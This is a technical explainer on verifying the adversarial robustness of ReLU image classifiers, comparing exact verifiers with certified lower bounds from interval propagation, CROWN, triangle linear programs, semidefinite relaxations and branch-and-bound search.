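# The cost of exact adversarial accuracy compared with certified lower bounds

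## What do exact and incomplete verifiers measure?

Adversarial accuracy is the share of a test set that a classifier labels correctly, both unaltered and after every small change an adversary is allowed to make. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example, or counterexample.

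Testing alone cannot establish exact adversarial accuracy. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Even if an adversary had only two choices for each pixel, there would be about 10^236 altered copies of a single digit. An attack program searches these copies for one that the network misclassifies. If it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have missed one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that many defences looked successful when published but were later broken by new attacks.

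A verifier analyzes all allowed perturbations of an image at once and can prove that none of them is a counterexample. Exact verifiers, called "complete" in much of the literature, can determine whether each image is robust if they have enough time, which may be very long. Incomplete verifiers are usually much faster and their proofs are just as valid, but they leave some robust images without a proof. The share of images that an incomplete verifier proves robust is therefore a lower bound on adversarial accuracy.

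### The classifier, the perturbation set and the margin

The networks in question are mostly ReLU classifiers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, and every layer except the last then replaces negative entries by zero. That replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad x^{(k)} = \max(0,\, z^{(k)}).$$

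The last layer produces one score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$, and the highest score decides the answer.

The perturbation set contains every input that the adversary may substitute for the original $x$. In the usual case no pixel may move by more than ε:

$$C_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\,\}.$$

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set with ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 in either direction. Some papers instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ set), so the same ε allows a quite different set of images.

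For an input with correct class $y$, the margin is the correct score minus the highest other score, and robustness depends on its smallest value over the perturbation set:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x'), \qquad m^*_\varepsilon(x) = \min_{x' \in C_\varepsilon(x)} m(x').$$

The input is robust if $m^*_\varepsilon(x) > 0$. Suppose a network gives a picture of a 3 the score 7.1 for "3" and 5.4 for "8", its nearest rival, so the margin is 1.7. The picture is robust if the worst permitted change lowers the margin to 0.4, but if that change lowers it to −0.2, the network classifies some altered copy as another digit. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses the opposite sign convention, subtracting the correct score from the wrong one, so a robust input has a negative worst-case margin.

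Adversarial accuracy at ε is the share of the $N$ test inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{AA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{\,i : m^*_\varepsilon(x_i) > 0\,\}}{N}.$$

An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure, because the unchanged image belongs to its own perturbation set. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some papers leave misclassified inputs out, which shrinks the denominator and raises the percentage.

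### Three outcomes for one input

A check on one input at one ε ends with a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or neither, which leaves the input undecided. Which of these outcomes a method can deliver depends on how it represents the set of final scores that the network can produce from the perturbation set. An exact verifier uses exactly this set of scores, as Tjeng and colleagues explain. An incomplete verifier uses a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains it.

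If the margin is positive throughout the larger collection, it is also positive throughout the smaller one, so the proof holds. But a negative margin somewhere in the larger collection may come from scores that the network can never produce. For the picture of the 3, whose true worst-case margin is 0.4, a loose relaxation might give a bound of −0.6, which doesn't show whether the picture is robust. A tighter relaxation with a bound of 0.1 would prove that it is.

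| Method | Proof of robustness | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | never | for some inputs | the rest |
| Incomplete verifier alone | for some robust inputs | never | the rest |
| Exact verifier, unlimited time | for every robust input | for every other input | never |
| Exact verifier with a cutoff | for some inputs | for some inputs | the rest |

Software packages often combine these parts, so a tool built around an incomplete verifier may also report counterexamples. It gets these by running the network on concrete images and uses the relaxation only for proofs.

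*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) compares the two kinds of verifier image by image in a table. The network is binarized, meaning its weights and activations take only two values, and the images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On image 19, both methods prove robustness. On image 8, the incomplete method reaches a bound of −68.50, which is inconclusive, while the exact solver finds a counterexample in 1.71 seconds. On image 1, the incomplete method proves robustness after about twenty minutes, while the exact solver has no answer after an hour. Neither settles image 7. An exact method is guaranteed to settle every image only if it has unlimited time, so under a time limit it may not settle more images than an incomplete one.

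Counterexamples are also easier for an outsider to check than proofs of robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when tools disagree in the field's annual contest, the tool that claims a violation must supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. To trust a proof of robustness, readers have to rely on the verifier's soundness, the property that every robustness proof it reports is correct.

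Papers use different names for a verifier's errors. Maleki and Adibi call a robust input without a proof a "false negative". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues, calls it a "false positive", because the verifier reports a violation that does not exist, and uses "false negative" for a missed violation. A missed violation would make the certified figure wrong, while a robust input without a proof only lowers it.

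### Certified, adversarial and attacked accuracy

Run a verifier and an attack on the same test set. Let $P$ be the inputs that the verifier proves robust, $R$ the inputs that really are robust, and $A$ the inputs on which the attack finds no error. If the verifier is sound, everything in $P$ belongs to $R$. Everything in $R$ belongs to $A$, because a robust input has no counterexample for an attack to find. Counting the members of each set and dividing by $N$ gives

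$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

The results of an attack and a verifier are guaranteed to bracket the exact adversarial accuracy only if both use the same network, inputs and perturbation set. If the attack runs on 10,000 test images and the verifier on only the first 200, the exact accuracy on either set may fall outside the range between the two percentages.

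An invented example with 100 images shows how the bounds on adversarial accuracy narrow. The network misclassifies 6 of the unperturbed images. An attack then finds counterexamples for 14 of the other 94, and verifiers check the remaining 80.

| Step | New results | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test | 6 errors | 0% | 94% |
| Attack | 14 counterexamples | 0% | 80% |
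| Incomplete verifier | 62 proofs | 62% | 80% |
| Exact verifier with a cutoff | 11 proofs, 2 counterexamples | 73% | 78% |
| Exact verifier, run to the end | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample | 77% | 77% |

The right-hand column counts every counterexample, whichever program found it. The incomplete verifier leaves 18 images undecided, and this verification gap is the difference between 80 and 62. Of the 18, 15 turn out to be robust, but the results at that stage were equally consistent with all or none of them being robust, so the midpoint between 62 and 80 is not an estimate of the true value. A paper that left out the 6 misclassified images would report the final result as 77 out of 94, or 81.9%, for the same network and the same proofs.

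Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, and the choice of verifier can change it greatly. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several verifiers on the same networks under $\ell_2$ perturbations. Its upper bound comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back into the perturbation set. For a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A-Adv, accuracy under this attack is 63.5% at a radius of 32/255. One fast incomplete verifier, α-CROWN, certifies 0.5%. The paper's own method, combined with a search that splits undecided cases into smaller ones, certifies 49%. A reader who saw only the 0.5% might think the network is fragile, even though at least 49% of the test images are provably safe.

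The same comparison includes an MNIST network on which α-CROWN certifies no images, while the stronger method certifies 84.5% and the network still classifies 84.5% correctly under attack. When the certified lower bound equals the upper bound from the attack, together they determine adversarial accuracy, even though neither program had to search exhaustively on every image.

Labels in published tables do not always match these definitions. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacked accuracy under the heading "PGD Adversarial Accuracy", next to a column headed "Verifiable Accuracy". Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", although *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses "empirical" for defences that have only withstood the known attacks. It is safer to go by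 how a number was obtained than by its label, because proofs give a lower bound on adversarial accuracy and failed attacks give an upper bound.

Some papers report adversarial error, which is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, so a lower bound on accuracy becomes an upper bound on error. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, report errors for an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. PGD finds errors on 4.10% of the test images, so accuracy is at most 95.90%. Their exact verifier, stopped at a time limit, finds errors on 4.21% and proves that the network is robust on 92.79%, so accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%. The certified figure in an error table is 100% minus the proportion proved robust, here 7.21%. It is therefore larger than the error found by attack, and a better verifier lowers it.

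### Two quantities called a lower bound on robustness

Everything so far fixes ε and counts images. Other papers fix one image and ask how much perturbation it tolerates. Bosman and colleagues call this the critical ε of the input:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \sup\{\,\varepsilon : m^*_\varepsilon(x) > 0\,\},$$

with the value 0 for an image that the network already misreads. Tjeng and colleagues work with the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change that fools the network, which in theory differs from the critical ε by an indistinguishably small amount. An incomplete verifier can supply a lower bound on this quantity, often under the name of certified radius.

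"A lower bound on robustness" may refer to a percentage of a test set at one ε or to a distance for one image. The two are related because perturbation sets are nested. Every image available to the adversary at ε = 0.1 is also available at ε = 0.2, so a proof at 0.2 also holds at 0.1, and a counterexample at 0.1 is also valid at 0.2. Adversarial accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs whose critical ε, written $\varepsilon^*(x)$, is greater than ε, leaving aside inputs where the two are equal. It never rises as ε grows.

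Repeated yes-or-no checks can narrow down the critical ε. Suppose an exact verifier proves a digit robust at 0.1 and finds a counterexample at 0.3. A check at 0.2 yields a proof, so the critical ε lies between 0.2 and 0.3. A check at 0.25 yields a counterexample, which narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.25. Each check that returns a proof or a counterexample halves the interval, so ten of them shrink it about a thousandfold. Bosman and colleagues speed this up by checking several values of ε in parallel and stopping any checks that an earlier result makes redundant.

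A binary search cannot halve the range of ε after an undecided check, because the check doesn't show whether ε is too large or too small. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) limits the time for each check, so its search returns a lower and an upper bound on the largest ε that the verifier could prove. An incomplete verifier alone can provide only a lower bound. After a failed check, the search moves to a smaller ε, and the last ε verified is a certified radius.

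Certified accuracy at a chosen ε can be computed by counting the test images whose certified radius is at least ε, but it can't be recovered from the average radius. For example, if every image has a critical ε of 0.10 on one network, while on another half the images have 0.20 and the rest have 0, both networks average 0.10. At ε = 0.05 their adversarial accuracies are 100% and 50%; at ε = 0.15 they are 0% and 50%. Bosman and colleagues argue for publishing the whole distribution for a similar reason: a single percentage at a single ε doesn't show how close each image is to failing.

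Plots of margin bounds need similar caution. Chiu and colleagues average their lower bounds over 20 images and nine wrong classes, plot the average against the perturbation radius, and mark where it crosses zero as the average radius that a method certifies. For a single image, the radius where the lowest of the nine bounds crosses zero is a certified radius. The crossing of the averaged curve measures how tight the method is, but it is not an average certified radius, because a few images with large margins can keep the average above zero after the bounds for others have turned negative.

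Randomized smoothing also assigns each input a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues explain that this radius applies to a new classifier, which returns the class the original network predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. The results therefore do not bound the original network's adversarial accuracy. Sampling establishes the radius only with a stated probability.

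## How do incomplete verifiers obtain a bound cheaply, and what do they lose?

Incomplete verifiers use a relaxation to bound the worst-case margin from below. The main relaxations are interval propagation, linear bound propagation, the triangle linear program and semidefinite programs. They differ in how much information they keep about dependencies between neurons, and keeping more usually takes more time.

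A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use it to contrast two of the relaxations. Take (0, 0) as the original input and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 1:

$$x_1, x_2 \in [-1,1], \quad h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \quad \text{margin} = c - h_1 - h_2.$$

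The constant $c$ is the margin at the original input. The worst-case margin is $c$ minus the largest value of $h_1+h_2$, which is 2. If both neurons are positive, the $x_2$ terms cancel and the sum is $2x_1$. If only one is positive, the sum is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$. Each of these is at most 2. The input is robust when $c$ is above 2, but a verifier that can only show $h_1+h_2 \le 3$ needs $c$ above 3 to prove it.

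### Interval propagation

Interval propagation gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. To find the highest input to a neuron, it multiplies each positive weight by the top of the matching range and each negative weight by the bottom. For the lowest input it does the reverse. If $W_+$ holds the positive weights of a layer, $W_-$ the negative ones, and $l$ and $u$ the ends of the incoming ranges, then

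$$\underline{z} = W_+\,l + W_-\,u + b, \qquad \overline{z} = W_+\,u + W_-\,l + b.$$

The ReLU then replaces any negative end by zero.

In the example, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both range from −2 to 2, so each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, and their sum is at most 4. However, $h_1$ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and $h_2$ only at (1, −1). Intervals don't include which input produces each extreme, so the method adds two worst cases that cannot happen together.

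The calculation uses each weight only a few times, so for $L$ layers of $n$ neurons it needs on the order of $Ln^2$ multiplications, about as much computation as running the network on a handful of images. The ranges grow looser with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Training can compensate for some of this looseness. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) cite work by Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks against interval bounds in 2018 and reached the best certified accuracy of the time.

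### Linear bound propagation: CROWN and α-CROWN

Linear bound propagation stores formulas where interval propagation stores numbers. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set is already linear there: it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be negative or positive, need a relaxation. If such an input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

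$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the margin and works back towards the input. It replaces each neuron that lowers the margin with its upper line and each neuron that raises the margin with its lower line. It then writes the neurons' inputs in terms of the previous layer and repeats. The result is a linear function $a^\top x + b$ that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set. For an $\ell_\infty$ set around $x_0$, the minimum of this function is $a^\top x_0 - \varepsilon\lVert a\rVert_1 + b$, where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, so CROWN needs no optimization software.

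Both neurons in the example lower the margin, and both have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper line is $1 + z/2$ for each:

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; c - \Big(1+\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Big) - \Big(1+\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2}\Big) = c - 2 - x_1 \;\ge\; c - 3.$$

This gives a bound of 3 on $h_1+h_2$, compared with 4 from intervals. The bound is tighter because the formulas retain the fact that $x_2$ raises one neuron and lowers the other, so $x_2$ cancels. The method loses precision because its straight upper lines don't follow the bend in the ReLU. At the input (1, 0), both neurons equal 1, but the upper lines allow 1.5 for each.

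The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN needs a range for every unstable neuron before it can bound the margin. It finds these ranges by running the same backward substitution for each neuron in each layer, which makes its running time quadratic in the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues point out. A network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons has $Ln$ neurons to bound, and each requires a pass through up to $L$ layers of $n^2$ weights, for a total of roughly $L^2n^3$ multiplications. For five layers of 100 neurons, that is about 25 million multiplications, compared with 50,000 for intervals. These computations are matrix products, which graphics processors handle well.

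The slope α played no part in the example, since both neurons needed their upper lines. Suppose instead that the margin is $c + h_1 - h_2$. The true minimum of $h_1 - h_2$ is −2, at the input (1, −1). Using the lower line for $h_1$ and the upper line for $h_2$ gives

$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; \big(\alpha - \tfrac12\big)x_1 + \big(\alpha+\tfrac12\big)x_2 - 1.$$

With α = 0, the minimum of the right-hand side is −2, which is exact. With α = 1, it is −3, worse than the −2 from plain intervals. CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule meant to keep the line close to the ReLU, but here every slope leaves the same area between the line and the ReLU, so closeness doesn't show which slope gives the better bound.

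α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to suit the margin in question. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all of them a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point without endangering the proof. Each adjustment takes roughly another pass through the network, so a hundred of them cost on the order of a hundred times as much as one pass.

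### The triangle linear program

The triangle relaxation bounds each unstable neuron with two lower lines, $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, and the upper line. On a graph of $h$ against $z$, the three lines enclose a triangle. A linear program then minimizes the margin over all inputs and neuron values that satisfy these inequalities and the network's linear layers. The linear program applies both lower lines at once, whereas linear propagation uses a single lower line for each neuron, chosen in advance. Given the same ranges $l$ and $u$, α-CROWN can approach the linear program's bound by finding good slopes, but it can't exceed it.

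The linear program also gives 3 for the example, because only the upper lines affect the result. Its solution is the input (1, 0) with $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. On that input, each neuron in the actual network outputs 1, so the margin is $c-2$. If $c = 1.5$, the margin is −0.5 and the input is a counterexample. If $c = 2.5$, the margin is 0.5 and the apparent violation exists only in the relaxation.

The program has variables for every neuron, and Salman and colleagues found that solving it takes longer as a network becomes wider or deeper. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about five minutes per image on a four-core processor for networks with at most 500 hidden neurons, even though they computed the hidden neurons' ranges with interval arithmetic. Computing those ranges with linear programs as well gives a tighter bound but requires solving many more programs. Salman and colleagues estimate that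 a network with 10,000 neurons requires about 10,000 linear programs per image.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The equation $h(h-z)=0$ forces $h$ to equal either 0 or $z$, and the conditions $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ make it the larger of the two. The products of variables make this description hard to optimize over, so the relaxation collects them in a matrix and treats each entry as a separate variable. It then requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This condition is weaker than requiring each entry to equal the product it replaced, but an optimizer can handle it efficiently.

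Geometrically, the relaxation replaces each number with a vector. Raghunathan and colleagues introduce a unit vector $e$ to represent the number 1. A variable's value is then the component of its vector along $e$, and the product of two variables is the dot product of their vectors. If all the vectors point along $e$ or directly against it, they describe values the network can actually produce, but the relaxation also allows vectors that point in other directions.

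This picture makes it possible to work out the example by hand. The condition $x_1^2 \le 1$ limits the vector $x_1$ to length 1, and likewise for $x_2$. The equation $h_1^2 = h_1(x_1+x_2)$ places $h_1$ on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $x_1+x_2$. The component of $h_1$ along $e$ is therefore at most half the component of $x_1+x_2$ plus half its length. Adding the corresponding limit for $h_2$ gives

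$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; x_1\!\cdot e + \tfrac12\big(\lVert x_1+x_2\rVert + \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\big) \;\le\; 1+\sqrt2 \;\approx\; 2.41.$$

The last step holds because the squares of the two lengths add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. The relaxation reaches this value when $x_1$ equals $e$ and $x_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $e$. That solution assigns $x_2$ the value 0 and its square the value 1, which is impossible for a real number.

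Four values of $c$ show which cases each bound settles:

| Method | Bound on $h_1+h_2$ | c = 1.5 | c = 2.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | undecided | undecided | undecided | robust |
| CROWN, triangle program | 3 | undecided | undecided | robust | robust |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | undecided | robust | robust | robust |
| True maximum | 2 | not robust | robust | robust | robust |

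At $c = 2.5$ the input is robust, but neither interval bounds nor the triangle relaxation proves it. The semidefinite program proves it, with a margin bound of only 0.09.

The semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear program's can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer with $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden neurons and random weights of +1 or −1, and bound the sum of the neurons as in the example. The linear program's bound is at least $md/2$, while with high probability the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. When $m = d$, the linear program's bound grows at least as fast as $m^2$, and the semidefinite bound grows no faster than $m^{1.5}$.

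For a single ReLU taken alone, however, the triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound than the semidefinite program. In deep networks, the semidefinite program also depends on methods that take less computation. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the constraints based on interval ranges for the intermediate layers, it certified fewer than 10% of the images.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The matrix has a row and a column for every input and neuron, so doubling the network quadruples the number of entries. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) state in *(DNN)²* that each iteration of the usual solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's side, so doubling the network makes each iteration take about eight times as long. Raghunathan and colleagues report an average of 25 minutes per image, five times as long as their linear program.

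A solver may also fail to return a usable bound. In an MNIST test by Maleki and Adibi, a semidefinite verifier certified 22% of the inputs, and adding a looser linear program raised this to 36%, which they attribute to the semidefinite solver failing to converge on some inputs. They also describe SDP-CROWN, a hybrid that adds constraints from the semidefinite relaxation to linear propagation. It gives tighter bounds than CROWN and still scales to deep networks.

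### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. Intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN and the triangle program all relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input, so none of them can produce a better bound than a triangle program whose intermediate ranges also come from triangle programs. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They prove that it also applies when a verifier solves the dual problem, searching for the best multipliers on the constraints instead of the worst neuron values.

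Salman and colleagues computed the barrier to see whether it mattered in practice. They solved a linear program for each bound of each hidden neuron, and then one for each wrong class. At ten seconds per program, ten images on one network of 10,000 neurons would take a single machine about 11 days. They spread the work over 1,000 machines, ran around 100 million jobs, and used more than 22 years of processor time.

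All this computation produced a modest improvement. One MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained at ε = 0.1. A fast linear propagation method certified 28.66% of the test images, and the best possible triangle program certified 38.41%. Accuracy under attack was 84.14%. An exact solver with an hour per image proved 65.63% of the images robust, so the relaxation accounted for at least 27 percentage points of the gap between 38.41% and 84.14%. Images that were not robust could account for some of the rest.

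The barrier mattered much less for a network of the same size that was trained to minimize the fast method's bound. For that network, the fast method certified 81.68%, the best triangle program certified 82.76%, and accuracy under attack was 86.61%. How much a quickly computed bound loses therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

Salman and colleagues also measured certified radii on ten images per network. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. The gap seems to grow with depth. Among adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the average attack size was about 1.9 times the average certified radius with two hidden layers and 3.7 times with nine. Ten images are too few for precise ratios, but the trend is consistent with how the method works, because a loose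 range in an early layer widens the triangles in every later one.

### Tighter relaxations and their cost

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU using only its own input $z$. In the example, $z = x_1 + x_2$ is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, −1), so the triangle permits $h_1 = 1$ at either point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so its bound on $h_1$ can differ between the two points. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $h_1$ is at most $1+x_2$ and $h_2$ is at most $1-x_2$. Each inequality involves only one neuron, but adding them gives $h_1+h_2 \le 2$, the true maximum.

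A neuron with many inputs may have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but a fast routine finds the useful ones as needed. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses that routine in both a linear-programming verifier and a propagation method. In its experiments, the propagation method surpassed the strongest verifier subject to the barrier, so this improvement doesn't require giving up fast propagation. The propagation method is still incomplete because, in deeper layers, it assumes the incoming neurons vary independently within their ranges and so loses the relations among them.

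Multi-neuron constraints restore some of those relations by relaxing several ReLUs together. The two ReLU inputs in the example, $z_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1-x_2$, each range from −2 to 2, but $|z_1|+|z_2|$ is never more than 2, so the possible pairs fill only a diamond inside the square given by the separate ranges. A ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, so again $h_1+h_2 \le 2$.

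The number of possible groups rises quickly. A thousand unstable neurons form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the joint region for a group becomes harder to compute as the group grows. Practical methods therefore choose a limited number of groups and approximate their regions. PRIMA, a multi-neuron verifier that Chiu and colleagues cite, does this. It gives tighter bounds than the triangle but needs considerably more computation than simple propagation.

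A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies and that some solutions of the relaxation violate. The inequality $h_1+h_2 \le 2$ is one, since it excludes the triangle program's solution $h_1=h_2=1.5$. Linear propagation can use a cut without calling a solver. The quantity $h_1+h_2-2$ is never positive, so adding any non-negative multiple β of it to the margin leaves a valid lower bound:

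$$c - h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; c - h_1 - h_2 + \beta\,(h_1+h_2-2).$$

Setting β = 0 gives the earlier bound of $c-3$, while β = 1 cancels the neuron terms and gives the exact bound, $c-2$. Each cut adds only one multiplier for the verifier to adjust, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. Finding useful cuts takes more computation. Some verifiers take them from an integer-programming solver, and others from cases that a branch-and-bound search has already settled, so they still do some of the computation that exact checking requires. Splitting the example by the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ would also give $c-2$, but in a large network the number of such cases can grow exponentially.

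Zhang and colleagues tighten the semidefinite program. They write each ReLU's input as the difference of two non-negative parts, $z = h - g$, where $h$ is the ReLU's output and $g$ is the amount by which $z$ falls below zero. The product of any two of these parts must be non-negative, but the ordinary semidefinite program doesn't enforce this for every pair. In the solution that gave 2.41, the entry representing the product of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is about −0.21. Their doubly non-negative relaxation requires every such entry to be at least zero, which rules out that solution and lowers the bound.

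Zhang and colleagues compared the relaxation with an exact solver on small networks of varying width and depth, each with two inputs and random weights. The relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances. They leave open whether this would hold for larger, trained networks.

Solving this relaxation directly is even less practical than solving the ordinary semidefinite program. In a timing test on artificial networks of equal width and depth, the standard solver ran out of memory at a width of 11. Zhang and colleagues avoid the full matrix by writing it as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, which reduces the unknowns from $n^2$ to $2n$. Solving times then grew far more slowly.

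The smaller problem can have several local minima, so a solver may stop at one that lies above the relaxation's true minimum. Its value is then not a safe lower bound on the margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a certificate that the solver has reached the global minimum. The search succeeded in 95% of queries on networks with ten hidden neurons, but it is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original. They leave a scalable version to future work.

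## Why can exact checking take so long, and what makes it faster?

Fixing the sign of every unstable neuron's input makes a ReLU network linear, so a linear program can find its smallest margin. Exact checking can take long because there are so many sign combinations, up to 2^121 (about 2.7 × 10^36) for 121 unstable neurons. Exact verifiers avoid checking most of these one by one because a single bound from an incomplete verifier can often settle a large group of combinations.

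### Worst-case difficulty

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether a network has any input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample fits this form because each pixel must stay within ε of its original value and a wrong score must at least equal the correct one. The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution by running the network on it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP translates into this one, so a fast method for verification would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

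The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can test the example clause:

$$\max(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1-c)) = \max(0,\; c - a - b).$$

It outputs 1 if the values violate the clause, which happens only at $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, and otherwise 0.

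An adversary can also choose values between 0 and 1, so the network has to penalize them. The expression that Katz and colleagues use for this step doesn't exclude values in the middle, such as ½, but another one does. The quantity $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so it is zero only at the two ends. Adding both kinds of terms gives a margin:

$$m(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\,1-q_1-q_2-q_3) \;+\; \sum_j \big(x_j - \max(0,\,2x_j-1)\big).$$

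Each $q$ is either a variable $x_j$ or $1-x_j$. The margin is never negative, and it reaches zero only where the variables solve the puzzle. For ε = ½, the input whose coordinates are all ½ is robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast exact verifier for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly. The network needs only one hidden layer.

This result concerns the hardest networks of each size. It doesn't predict how long a particular trained classifier will take to check, because training doesn't normally produce networks that encode hard logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. Although 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10^90 sign combinations, the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. But those networks take only a few sensor values as input, and *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness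 Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes the same verifier as computationally infeasible even for a small MNIST network.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng and colleagues describe each unstable neuron exactly by adding a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

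With $a=0$, the third inequality forces $h$ to be 0, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. With $a=1$, the last inequality forces $h$ to equal $z$, and the first requires $z \ge 0$. Stable neurons don't need a variable like $a$, and the rest of the network is linear, so the whole check becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for which commercial solvers exist.

If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle relaxation. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the triangle program's solution had input (1, 0) and both hidden neurons at 1.5, which corresponds to $a = 3/4$ for each. An exact solver has to rule out such fractional solutions.

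The ends of a neuron's input range, $l$ and $u$, appear as coefficients in the relaxation, so a loose range weakens it. Suppose the input $z$ lies between −1 and 9. At $z=0$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows up to 0.9. Several earlier verifiers used the same magnitude for both ends, which would widen this range to −9 to 9 and allow an output of up to 4.5.

Tjeng and colleagues encode the highest score of any wrong class in a similar way, with a 0-or-1 variable for each class that could have it. Their verifier eliminates a class if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

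### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers and most specialized exact verifiers search by branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that several verifiers with quite different origins, including Reluplex, are versions of the same procedure:

1. Start a list of open cases with the whole perturbation set as its only entry.
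2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin with an incomplete verifier. If the bound is positive, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case. If the margin is zero or negative on any of them, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If there is still no answer, choose an unstable neuron and add two cases to the list, one with $z \le 0$ and one with $z \ge 0$.
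5. Repeat from step 2. If the list becomes empty, the input is robust.

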